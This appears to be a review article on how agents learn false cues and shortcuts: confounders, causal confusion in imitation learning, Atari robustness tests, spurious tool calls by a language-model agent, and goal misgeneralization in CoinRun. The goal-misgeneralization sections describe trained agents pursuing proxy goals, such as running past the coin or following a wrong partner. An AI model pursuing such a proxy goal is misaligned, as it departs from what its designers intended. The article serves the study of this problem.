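# Environments that mislead agents about cause and effect: confounders, false cues and shortcut learning

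## Correlation, causation and what an agent can learn by acting

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes an environment, chooses actions, and succeeds or fails depending on the results. Examples include a chess program, a robot arm, and a language model that runs experiments to work out how a simulated machine behaves. An agent can do well in training by learning to rely on a feature of its environment that accompanies success but doesn't cause it. Its performance then collapses when that feature no longer accompanies success. Researchers have found this pattern in many trained systems. They also build environments designed to produce it, to see which agents fail there and which training methods help.

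The problem also affects systems that are not agents. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes an image classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan. Because pneumonia is far more common at some hospitals than at others, it could make a fairly good guess from the hospital alone.

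An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a number, the reward, after each action, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise the total reward over time, usually giving later rewards somewhat less weight. Learning is online when the agent acts in the environment and learns from its own results, and offline when it has only a fixed set of records, often of somebody else's behaviour.

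In imitation learning, the agent learns a task from an expert's demonstrations instead of from a reward. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, trains a model to predict the expert's action from the observation, much as one would train a classifier. This procedure does not distinguish what the expert was responding to from what merely happened to be in view. As a result, giving the learner more information can make it perform worse, as de Haan et al. (2019) point out in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. Causal confusion means mistaking a correlate of the right action or outcome for its cause.

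### Confounders, causal models and interventions

*Causal Inference in Clinical Research* (Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary study in which people without gum disease own more bookshelves than people with it. The samples are large and representative, and the result holds up year after year. Still, giving people bookshelves would not prevent gum disease. Richer and better-educated people buy more books and also see the dentist more often, so socioeconomic position affects both variables. A variable that causes two others and so makes them correlate is a confounder, and it is hidden if the agent cannot observe it. The association between bookshelves and gum health is a spurious correlation, meaning that it does not come from one variable causing the other, and it can vanish when conditions change.

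A spurious correlation can persist, though. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which are correlated because both depend on the moon. Altering the tide would not change the light, but the relationship is probably stable and could be useful for prediction. Whether a spurious correlation does harm depends on how it is used and on whether whatever produces it stays the same.

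The usual notation is the structural causal model (SCM), a set of equations giving each variable as a function of its direct causes and independent noise. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect turns the equations into a causal graph. An intervention, written do(X = x), sets X to the value x from outside. In the SCM, this means replacing the equation for X with the constant x and leaving every other equation alone, so that X no longer depends on its usual causes. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among the cases where X happened to equal x, while P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y if somebody set X to x in every case.

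### A lamp and a door

Take a room with a lamp and a closed door. Sometimes there is a reward behind the door. A power supply that nobody in the room can see drives both the lamp and the machine that delivers the reward. The SCM has three equations:

- power is on or off, each with probability 1/2;
- the lamp matches the power, except in a random 10% of rounds, when it does the opposite;
- the reward matches the power (present when it is on, absent when it is off), except in a random 20% of rounds, when it does the opposite.

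In a thousand rounds, the power is on about 500 times, and the lamp is lit in 450 of those. The lamp is also lit in 50 of the 500 rounds without power. If somebody overrides the wiring and lights the lamp by hand in every round, this doesn't affect the power, which is still on half the time.

| | Rounds | Power on | Reward present | Share with reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp happens to be lit | 500 | 450 | 370 | 0.74 |
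| Somebody lights the lamp | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 0.50 |

As formulas:

P(reward | lamp on) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

P(reward | do(lamp on)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50

The chance of a reward given the power, 0.8 if it is on and 0.2 if it is off, is the same in both lines, and only the weights differ. A lamp that lights by itself makes it 90% likely that the power is on, but a lamp that somebody has lit is not evidence about the power, so the probability stays at 50%. If the power were visible, the lamp would add no information about the reward. When the power is on, for example, the reward is there 80% of the time whether the lamp is lit or dark.

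### Why acting does not settle the matter

In each round, an agent in the room sees the lamp and may open the door. Opening it subtracts 0.6 from the agent's score, and a reward adds 1. When the lamp is lit, opening the door gains 0.74 − 0.6 = 0.14 on average. When the lamp is dark, the chance of a reward is 0.26, so opening the door loses 0.34 on average. An agent that tries the door at random for a while will learn to open it only when the lamp is lit.

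There is a serious argument that learning by acting should protect an agent from mistaking correlation for causation. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) argues that in online learning, ordinary conditional probabilities are already causal ones. The agent has access to the causes of its own actions, so no unobserved factor can influence both the action and the reward. The paper gives the example of a hockey player who shoots only when he is healthy and close to the goal, and who scores only if the goalkeeper is also unfit. Each player's health is a coin flip. A coach who cannot see the player's health notes that half of all close-range shots go in. If the coach then orders players near the goal to shoot regardless, only a quarter of the shots will go in, because half of those players are injured. The player knows whether he is healthy, so his estimate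 of the chance of scoring is the same whether he chooses to shoot or is ordered to.

For Schulte and Poupart, then, offline learning is dangerous when the learner sees less than the person it learns from. By this argument, learning offline from the games of Go masters, an early stage in training AlphaGo, is safe because the whole board is visible. In the dangerous case, the worse action can even look better in the data. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives the example of a clinic where physicians give one treatment to the oldest fifth of patients and another to everybody else, and where only the younger patients ever recover. In the records, nobody who received the first treatment recovers, against 37.5% of those who received the second. If the treatments were assigned without regard to age, the recovery rates would be 40% for the first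 and 30% for the second.

The argument about online learning is correct while its premise holds, but it applies only to actions. (A casino discussed later breaks the premise, because a hidden factor there influences both the gamblers' choices and the payouts.) In the lamp room, the agent chooses whether to open the door, so 0.74 is a good causal estimate of what opening it brings when the lamp is lit. But the agent never sets the lamp, so everything it has learned about that cue comes from watching. Suppose an electrician puts the lamp on a timer unrelated to the power. The same policy now finds a reward behind only half the doors it opens and loses 0.10 per door on average. The agent's estimate was correct for the old wiring, but nothing it did there could have shown that the estimate depended on the wiring.

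Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point about recommendation systems. If the items that users click on during training always come with some irrelevant feature, such as clickbait wording, a system that learns from its own recommendations can still end up with a policy based on that feature. Lyle, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Resolving Causal Confusion in Reinforcement Learning via Robust Exploration*, showed that causal confusion does occur in online learning, "contrary to popular belief", and that it can lead to catastrophic failure after even a mild change of conditions. When exploration is insufficient, it affects many algorithms, including some that are mathematically guaranteed to behave near-optimally in their training environment. This is consistent with Schulte and Poupart, because such a guarantee covers only the causal structure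 of the training environment.

More experience of the same kind does not help either. After a million rounds the agent's estimate is still 0.74, with a smaller margin of error. Lange and Kording (2025) write in *Causality in the human niche* that confounding calls for expert knowledge about which causal models are plausible, or for a different kind of data, such as the results of interventions. Their example is a light switch. Somebody who only sees the switch and the light change together might suspect that another person is working both. Flipping the switch themselves, at a time they choose, mostly removes that suspicion. An agent with a switch for the lamp could do the same and would find the 0.50, but an agent that can only open doors cannot run this experiment.

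The lamp is what the rest of the literature would treat as a false cue, an observable feature that predicts success in training but does not bring it about. A shortcut is a decision rule that works in training by using a false cue and fails where the cue and the outcome come apart. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) keeps the two levels separate in a helpful way: the spurious correlation is in the data, and the shortcut appears only when a model bases its decisions on it. (The same survey complains that many machine-learning papers write "confounder" when they mean the false cue itself.)

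So far the agent in the room has had no better cue than the lamp, so relying on it was reasonable. If the lamp and the reward always agree and the door has a small window, watching the lamp and looking through the window earn the same reward, and no test in that room can reveal which the agent is doing. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated the same problem with images. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network scored well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned positions. Exposing a shortcut requires a shifted environment, which is a test environment that removes or reverses a correlation that held in training.

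### How a cue can mislead

Deng and colleagues trace spurious correlations to two structures: a hidden common cause, and a common effect that determines which cases the learner sees. Agents also fail in other ways, so three more entries are worth adding to this list for them.

1. Hidden common cause: lamp ← power → reward. The cue and the outcome share a cause the agent cannot see, and the cue stops working when something else takes control of it.

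2. Selection: lamp → round goes into the log ← reward. Selection bias is a correlation created because the learner observes only some cases, chosen by their outcome or its effects. Let the lamp and the reward be two independent coin flips, and let the log leave out rounds in which neither came up. In the log, a lit lamp goes with a reward half the time and a dark lamp goes with one every time, so the lamp looks like bad news. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* mentions the classic medical case: among hospital patients, two risk factors can appear to exclude each other although they are unrelated in the general population.

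3. A proxy that can move without the true outcome: action → proxy, and action → outcome by some other route. Doctors once treated irregular heartbeats as a stand-in for cardiac death, as *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* recounts. A drug reduced the irregular heartbeats and won approval, and later trials found that it significantly raised the risk of cardiac death. An agent that learned to value the lamp, and then got hold of a switch for it, would make the lesser version of this mistake by lighting the lamp all day.

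4. Reversed sign: lamp ← power → reward again, except that power now turns the lamp off. The cue is as informative as ever and means the opposite. The old policy finds a reward behind only 26% of the doors it opens.

5. Coincidence through lack of variety: no arrow between cue and outcome, and no common cause that varies; the training environment simply never shows one without the other. In CoinRun, a platform game that researchers use for training agents, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites agents that confused running to the right with getting the coin, a case of goal misgeneralization, which has a section of its own below.

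Whether a feature is a false cue depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* uses photographs of waterbirds, most of which have water in the background. The water is a false cue for classifying the birds by anatomy, but it is the relevant feature for classifying them by habitat, where anatomy is the distraction. The correlation between waterbirds and water exists in the world. Other correlations come from how people gathered the data, as when every waterbird picture happens to carry a photographer's signature. Most of these are accidental, but some are deliberate.

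### What "adversarial" means here

In the following sections, an environment is adversarial when its designer arranges the evidence so that the natural correlational reading is wrong. The designer can fix everything in advance, so the agent need not face an opponent who reacts to it. Lange and Kording concede that a sceptic could worry about such a world even after flipping the switch, since the surroundings might be manipulating the sceptic's own choices. They think people in ordinary life can reasonably assume that such adversaries are rare, but a designer of test environments deliberately makes that assumption false.

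"Adversarial" has a more familiar use in machine learning, where it describes tiny changes to an input, often invisible to a person, that make a network misclassify it. An attack of that sort might alter a few pixels so that the agent's vision system registers a dark lamp as lit. This corrupts the observation but leaves the relation between the real lamp and the reward unchanged. In an adversarial environment as meant here, the lamp really is lit and the agent sees it correctly, but misinterprets what it indicates.

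Random noise does less damage to the lamp as a cue than reversed wiring does. If the lamp's error rate rises from 10% to 30%, a lit lamp still goes with a reward 62% of the time, just enough to make opening the door worthwhile. At a 50% error rate, the lamp carries no information and the figure falls to 50%. Noise of this kind can make the cue useless but no worse, whereas reversed wiring lowers the figure to 26%, and an agent would do better to ignore the lamp and leave the door shut. Methods that prepare an agent for noise therefore don't necessarily prepare it for reversed wiring. *Seeing Is Not Believing*, a paper on robust reinforcement learning, argues that the range of changes an agent has to withstand is hard to characterise because it depends on the hidden confounder and the causal structure, and that existing robust algorithms assume something simpler.

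## How agents come to rely on false cues

A learning algorithm adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the right ones. In the version of the room where the lamp and the reward always agree and the door has a small window, the agent gets the same loss in every round whether it watches the lamp or looks through the window. Which one it ends up using therefore depends on how easily it learns each of them.

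### Why the easier feature wins

A feature is predictive if it agrees with the outcome, and available if the learner can pick it up with little training. When two features are equally predictive, availability can determine which one the learner relies on, as a very small model shows.

Let y be +1 in rounds with a reward and −1 in rounds without one. The lamp is bright and reaches the model as a large signal, 3y. The view through the window is dim and arrives as y. The model multiplies each signal by a weight and adds the results:

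output = w₁ × lamp + w₂ × window

Both weights start at zero. The loss is the squared difference between the output and y. Training uses gradient descent, the standard method for neural networks, which repeatedly moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Each weight's step is proportional to the size of its signal, so w₁ grows three times as fast as w₂. Training ends when the output equals y, at w₁ = 0.3 and w₂ = 0.1. The lamp then supplies 0.9 of the output and the window 0.1.

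The loss is now zero, so more rounds of the same kind won't change the weights. If the electrician then reverses the wiring, the output in a round with a reward becomes −0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8. The model is then wrong in every round, even though the window was available and perfectly reliable throughout.

Early in training, a model can rely more on one cue than another even when that cue is less predictive. Suppose the lamp agrees with the reward in only 90% of rounds. The model can now reach zero loss only by ignoring the lamp, and with enough training it does. In the first steps, though, the lamp's contribution to the output still grows about seven times as fast as the window's. If training stops early, the model will rely mostly on the lamp.

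Real networks have many layers, and signal size is only one of the things that make a feature easy for them to learn. Geirhos and colleagues use the term "shortcut learning" for a group of problems that researchers had studied under separate names, such as dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect. They borrow the term "principle of least effort" from linguistics to describe the tendency to settle on whatever is easiest, and stress that what is easy depends on the learner. In their example, at least three rules separate stars from moons: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. The network that learned location had a separate weight for every pixel. A convolutional network could not have taken that shortcut, because it applies the same small filters all over the image.

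The loss function matters too. According to Geirhos and colleagues, the standard classification loss encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, and a modified version can force it to use all the available information.

Animals can also rely on false cues. Geirhos and colleagues recount a story about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, despite their poor colour vision, but were actually smelling the paint. Removing a misleading feature is not always enough to fix the problem. Amazon once built a hiring tool that favoured men, and removing applicants' names did not remove the bias, because the model could infer gender from other details such as the name of a women's college.

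### Copying an expert

De Haan et al. illustrate causal confusion in imitation learning with two driving models that have the same architecture. Model A receives images showing the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Model B receives the same images with the dashboard blacked out. Both reach a low training loss, but only B drives well on the road, because A has learned to brake when the light is on.

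A model that relies on a false cue can still have a low training loss. Suppose, for illustration, that the driver brakes five times in 1,000 video frames, for 20 frames each time, and the light in each frame shows whether the brake was on in the previous frame. The rule "brake when the light is on" misses the first frame of each stretch and brakes for one frame too long at the end. It makes ten errors, so it is 99% accurate. The five frames it misses, in which the driver reacted to something on the road, were the only ones that mattered, but they made up 0.5% of the data. On the road, the light is off when the car sets out, so the model doesn't brake, the light stays off, and the model never brakes.

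The confounder here is what the driver saw and did a moment ago, which affects both what is in view now, including the light, and what the driver does now. The light and the braking are correlated while the expert drives, but once the model drives, its own actions determine the light and the correlation disappears, even if the car and the road stay the same.

To test the idea, de Haan et al. added the expert's previous action to the observations in five standard control tasks. In three Atari games, it appeared on the screen as a small symbol. In MountainCar, where a car has to rock its way out of a valley, and Hopper, where a one-legged robot hops, it was an extra number in the observation. The comparison policies had the same architecture and demonstrations but no usable record of the previous action. All the policies predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on demonstrations they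 had not been trained on. But the policies given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the comparison policies or never did. In Pong, the policy given the symbol had a lower loss on the expert's data but also scored lower in play.

The first version of the paper gives the scores for the Atari games. A game of Pong ends when one side reaches 21 points, and the agent's score is its points minus its opponent's.

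| Policy | Pong | Enduro | UpNDown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous action not shown | 15.0 | 39.5 | 80.9 |
| Previous action shown | −4.0 | 30.5 | 24.8 |
| Not shown, compressed image | 12.3 | 36.7 | 54.5 |
| Shown, compressed image | −4.0 | 28.2 | 24.0 |
| Shown, compressed image, after targeted intervention | 11.6 | 32.4 | 66.3 |

The last row is the remedy that de Haan et al. propose. It works by trying out hypotheses about which inputs the expert was responding to:

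1. A separate network compresses each image into a few dozen numbers (30 for Pong). Its training encourages each number to stand for a different aspect of the picture.
2. Each number either influenced the expert or did not. With 30 numbers there are 2³⁰ combinations, more than a billion, and each is a candidate causal graph.
3. A single policy network learns to imitate the expert under all of them. In every training step a random subset of the numbers is set to zero, and the network also receives a list of which ones are still active.
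4. The policy then plays whole episodes, each with one subset active, and the learner records the total reward. A linear model estimates how much each number helps or hurts, and the next subsets favour those that seem to help.

The linear model makes the search feasible because it estimates 30 effects instead of a billion scores. In MountainCar and Hopper, the method found the correct set of causes within tens of episodes. A rival method, which trains the imitator until its whole trajectories resemble the expert's, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper. Another remedy, dropout, also blanks out random inputs during training but uses all of them when the agent acts. It helped in some tasks but did worse than no remedy in Pong, where it scored −8.3.

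De Haan et al. also tried asking the expert instead of playing for reward. Their method asks what the expert would do in the states where the candidate policies disagree most. It needed far fewer queries than DAgger, the standard technique of this kind, which has the expert label the states the learner reaches. To reach similar rewards, DAgger needed hundreds of queries in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper. Asking the expert did not work in the Atari games, however, perhaps because agreeing with the expert is an imperfect substitute for playing well.

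The method depends heavily on step 1, because if a single number mixes the ball's position with the printed symbol, no subset of the numbers can keep the position and drop the symbol. De Haan et al. tested this in MountainCar by rotating the observation so that every number became a blend of the original ones. The score fell from −137 to −145 with the reward-based search and from −140 to −165 with expert queries (closer to zero is better). The experiments were also easier than real life in that the researchers had planted a single, clearly separate false cue. De Haan et al. say they validated the remedy only in fairly simple synthetic settings.

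Their evidence that the problem arises even when no one plants a false cue comes from Wang and colleagues, who had trained two policies to drive in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. One of the policies also received the car's recent path.

| | With recent path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on the expert's data (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
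| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The policy that received the path predicted the expert's behavior better but drove worse. Ordinary overfitting would not explain this, because the policy also predicted better on demonstrations it had not trained on. The result is still only indirect evidence that the policy relied on a false cue, since nobody checked which parts of the path it used.

Researchers disagree about whether "causal confusion" is the right diagnosis. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that some earlier work rejected it and blamed covariate shift driven by feedback: the imitator makes a small mistake, ends up somewhere the expert never was, and makes larger mistakes there. That surely happens, but to every imitator, including those that never saw the previous action. The two policies in de Haan et al.'s experiments differed only in the extra input,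 so feedback alone can't account for the gap between them. The two explanations are also compatible, because a policy that copies its own last action readily prolongs a small mistake.

Most later remedies require less than a search over causal graphs. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses the copycat problem, in which a policy given a history of observations learns to repeat its previous action. Because the false cue is known in advance, the method can target it directly and needs no access to the environment during training. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) rely only on being able to choose the state in which a demonstration starts. They prove, under certain assumptions, that their method never hides a feature the expert was using, and demonstrate the method on two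 simple control systems.

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* lists several forms of reliance on false cues. In the inertia problem, a driving policy that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. Some general-purpose robot policies tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction, and many models that take both images and language barely react when the wording changes. Repeatedly asking the expert is a general remedy, but it takes up the expert's time. Without it, each form has so far needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that a fix for one form works on another.

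### Learning from reward

An agent that learns from recorded actions and rewards can be confused in much the same way. Gupta, Rudner and colleagues (2023) point out in *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that a policy based on a spurious correlation may look optimal during training if most of the data contain that correlation. Online learning ought to be safer because the agent sees the results of its own actions. For example, a policy that brakes only when the light is on would crash during training and lose reward.

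This protection covers only the situations the agent encounters. Lyle and colleagues therefore treat the data collection policy, the rule by which the agent acts while it is learning, as central. Suppose the lamp in the room has a switch at the far end of a long corridor. Flipping it would show that the lamp can be lit without any reward behind the door, while the window would remain a reliable cue. But the walk takes time and brings no reward, so an agent that already collects every reward has no reason to make it. As the agent explores less, it stops producing the only data that could separate the lamp from the window.

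Lyle and colleagues propose an exploration strategy that tests causal hypotheses by interacting with the environment, and report that it avoids causal confusion better than existing methods in a range of tasks. The strategy can help only if the agent can take some action that separates the cue from the cause, and in many environments no such action is available.

In Pong, for example, the computer opponent always moves its paddle down if the ball is below it and up if the ball is above. The height of the opponent's paddle is therefore a good guide to the height of the ball, whatever the agent does. Delfosse and colleagues (2024) found that trained agents use the paddle in this way, and that their performance drops when the researchers hide the opponent or change its behaviour. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) add in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*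 that importance maps, the usual diagnostic, would not have revealed this. These maps highlight the parts of the image that most influence a network's decision. In Pong they highlight the ball and both paddles, so the agent appears to be attending to all the right objects.

Blüml and colleagues extended this kind of test to many games. Earlier studies had mostly made games harder or more varied, so a drop in score might only have meant that the new task was too difficult. The researchers instead made games easier or changed details that shouldn't matter. The source code of the Atari games is not public, so they altered each game's memory while it ran. In the "lazy enemy" version of Pong, for example, they froze the opponent's paddle whenever the ball was travelling towards the agent. Their collection, HackAtari, contains more than 224 variations of over 33 games.

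They tested agents on 17 games and about 30 variations, mostly using networks that other groups had already trained. Each agent had trained on the original game for 200 million frames, more than five weeks of continuous play at Atari's 60 frames a second, and had no training on the variation. For comparison, 128 people recruited online each played one of 15 games. They practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes while their scores were recorded, and then played a variation for 15 minutes. The table shows scores on the original and the variation for three common learning algorithms (DQN, PPO and IMPALA) and for people.

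| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: lazy enemy | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Frostbite: ice floes lined up and still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Space Invaders: shields three pixels to the right | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
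| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

To compare games with different scoring, Blüml and colleagues first subtract what an agent pressing random buttons would get, about −20.6 in Pong. By that measure DQN loses 86% of its Pong performance against the lazy enemy and IMPALA 10%, while people gain 55%, though they still lose badly. Across the 15 games, people improved clearly in 13 and got worse in two, Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard algorithms, lost more than half its performance in ten of the 15. (Its average over all the variations nevertheless stayed above the level of expert human players, because it had started so far ahead.)

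Giving the agents a better description of the screen helps with some changes. Two versions of PPO that received only the objects on the screen still beat the lazy enemy by 12 points. Changes of colour mostly did not affect these "object-centric" agents, but they still failed after many changes to the way a game plays. The best of them, which choose their actions with decision trees, lost less than 30% in nine of the 15 games.

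Blüml and colleagues conclude that such agents consistently rely on shortcuts. For Pong this is convincing, because the false cue is known, the change breaks that cue and little else, and the ball stays in full view. The evidence from the other games is less clear. When the paddle and ball in Breakout turn red, the network receives images unlike any in its training and may fail to recognise the objects. That is a serious weakness, but colour was a good way to identify the ball, so the agent need not have relied on a false cue. In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who should reach her joey, but agents had learned to go after the monkeys, which also earns points, and this variation has no monkeys. The problem there is what the agent was pursuing, which the next section discusses.

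The human comparison is also looser than the paper's title implies. People always played the variation last, after about half an hour of practice, and could keep learning as they played it, whereas the networks were fixed. Some of the people's improvement probably came from practice. The agents also did not fail on every variation. When certain enemies in StarGunner stopped moving, DQN's score rose from about 59,000 to 235,000 and IMPALA's from 167,000 to 878,000. Still, practice can't explain why, when the traffic stopped in Freeway, people doubled their score while DQN, which had been crossing the road 27 times per game, never got across.

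### Language models that use tools

Language-model agents have already learned a great deal from text before anyone trains them to act, so a cue may mean something to them from the outset. Yang, Zhang and colleagues studied this in *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that could call a web search and a Python interpreter. They trained it on 500 factual questions, for which search is useful, and 500 difficult maths problems, for which Python is useful. The agent earned a reward only for a correct final answer.

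The researchers then added a cue to the questions. In one training run, every factual question began with a tag that looked like a reference to a web index, while the maths problems had no tag. Other runs used a tag reading "REFERENCE", or an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags, a format common in systems that look things up. None of these cues shows whether a search is necessary. But in training the cue appeared on exactly the questions where searching helped, so an agent that searched whenever it saw the cue would do as well as one that searched whenever it needed a fact.

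To separate the two rules, Yang and colleagues gave the trained agent pairs of maths questions that were identical except that one included the cue. Any difference in how often the agent searched must then come from the cue. They used problems like those seen in training and a separate set of school maths problems.

| Cue on factual questions in training | Searches on difficult maths, with cue / without | Searches on school maths, with cue / without |
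|---|---|---|
| Web-index tag | 22.6% / 2.7% | 40.1% / 0.9% |
| Answer-format instruction | 23.4% / 1.7% | 9.5% / 0.0% |
| "REFERENCE" tag | 9.5% / 1.8% | 21.3% / 1.2% |

The rise of "up to 39%" reported in the abstract is in percentage points. The web-index tag raised the share of school maths problems on which the agent searched the web from 0.9% to 40.1%. An agent trained on the same questions without any cue searched on at most 4% of problems, whether or not the tag was present.

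This would have been hard to detect from the answers alone. The agent solved 83.0% of the school problems with the web-index tag present and 84.4% without it. It could make a pointless search, ignore the result and still get the right answer. The answer-format instruction did more harm, lowering accuracy from 93.4% to 81.6%.

Yang and colleagues also reversed the experiment by attaching cues that suggest programming, such as the header of a Python notebook cell, to the maths problems. They expected needless Python calls on factual questions and found almost none. The notebook header lowered the rate by 0.3 points on questions like those in training. Their explanation is that the agent had learned to use the search tool well but not Python, so it had no reliable habit of using Python that could become linked to the cue. During training, its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45%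 to about 75%, while its accuracy on maths stayed between 45% and 50%.

Another possible explanation was that the programming cues were weaker, so Yang and colleagues swapped the cues. Programming cues on the factual questions, which the agent did learn to answer, raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points. Search-like cues on the maths problems had no meaningful effect on Python use. A large effect appeared only when the agent was learning to use the tool well and the cue already suggested that tool.

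This fits the account of availability above. The programming cue predicted the factual questions just as well as the web-index tag, but the model learned to rely on it far less readily, presumably because nothing in its earlier training connected a notebook header with searching the web. The claim about competence is harder to judge. In these experiments the well-learned tool was always the search engine and the badly learned one was always Python, so some other difference between the tools could have produced the same pattern. An agent that had also mastered Python would be a better test. Each result also comes from a single training run of one model.

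Yang and colleagues tested how reliable a cue has to be before an agent relies on it. They used the answer-format instruction as the cue and varied the share of training questions containing it that were factual. When that share was 100%, the cue added 21.7 points to needless searches on difficult maths. It added about 12 points at 90% and 80%, and none at 70%. They call this a threshold and leave open whether it holds for other cues and longer training.

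They also found a remedy, which is to penalise unnecessary tool calls. Another language model judges each call, and the agent loses 0.5 from its reward if a competent model could have answered the question without the tool. With this penalty, the cues added at most 0.3 points to searches on maths problems, and accuracy did not fall. The published scores for this remedy cover only maths problems, where the right number of searches is roughly zero, so they do not show whether the agent still searched when a factual question required it.

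### Where the three cases differ

In all three settings, the agent's rule works on the training distribution, so testing on more data from that distribution doesn't reveal that the rule relies on a false cue. Such testing is most misleading in imitation learning, where choosing the policy with the lowest loss on unseen demonstrations would have picked the wrong one in both Pong and *Grand Theft Auto V*.

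The shortcut fails under different conditions in each setting. An imitator that relies on its previous action fails as soon as it takes control, even in the same environment where the expert succeeded. An agent that has learned online from reward has already been in control for millions of steps, so any shortcut that fails under its own actions has already lowered its reward. The shortcuts that survive are the ones the training environment never penalises, and they can go unnoticed until somebody changes the environment, for instance by freezing a paddle. Even a change of conditions may not expose the tool-using agent's shortcut, because the needless search usually doesn't make the answer worse. Detecting it then requires comparing the agent's decision to search with and without the cue.

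A remedy for one false cue may therefore not work for another. De Haan et al. can search for the right subset of an imitator's inputs because a policy that uses the wrong subset earns less reward. The same method would reveal little about a Pong agent that tracks the opponent's paddle, since in ordinary Pong tracking the paddle earns nearly the same reward as tracking the ball. That agent needs games in which the paddle's position doesn't match the ball's. Yang and colleagues instead added a reward for the decision whether to search, which requires a judge that can already tell when a search is necessary.

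## Wrong goals that fit every training level, and choosing levels that expose them

The agents that chased monkeys in Kangaroo were doing something the game awards points for, but an agent can also learn to pursue the wrong goal when the reward is exactly what its designer intended. This can happen if pursuing a second goal, the proxy, produces the same behaviour as pursuing the intended goal in every training level, and so earns the same reward. Goal misgeneralization is shortcut learning at the level of goals, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

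Competence can make the failure worse. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following a partner who knew it. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that always chose a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and scored far below a random policy, even though it could observe its penalties. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which does little harm.

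The exact definition of goal misgeneralization is not settled. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compare how probable an agent's path would be if the agent were optimising some reward with how probable it would be if the agent were mechanically mapping observations to actions. They count the case as goal misgeneralization if the path is more probable under the first explanation and the agent still earns little reward. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that this does not specify how low the reward must be. Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be able to achieve the intended goal, in the sense that a small amount of extra tuning would get it to do so. They do not require the network to contain any representation of a goal.

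### CoinRun

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still handled the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and kept running to the end of the level.

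The researchers also trained a series of agents, each with the coin placed randomly in a larger share of the training levels. With 2% of levels randomised, agents ran past the coin far less often, and larger shares reduced the failure further. So the agents could learn to go for the coin, and needed random placement in only a small minority of levels to do so. The 100,000 original levels varied in almost every respect except the coin's position.

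The score on the random-placement test needs a baseline, because an agent running to the right will hit some coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, found that a standard trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a crude policy that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava, which alone could explain the difference.

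Shah and colleagues ran a cleaner control by making the coin invisible to the same agent, and the agent's score hardly changed. Langosco and colleagues had also used an invisible coin as a baseline. Their agents missed the visible coin somewhat less often than the baseline predicted, so those agents may not have ignored it entirely.

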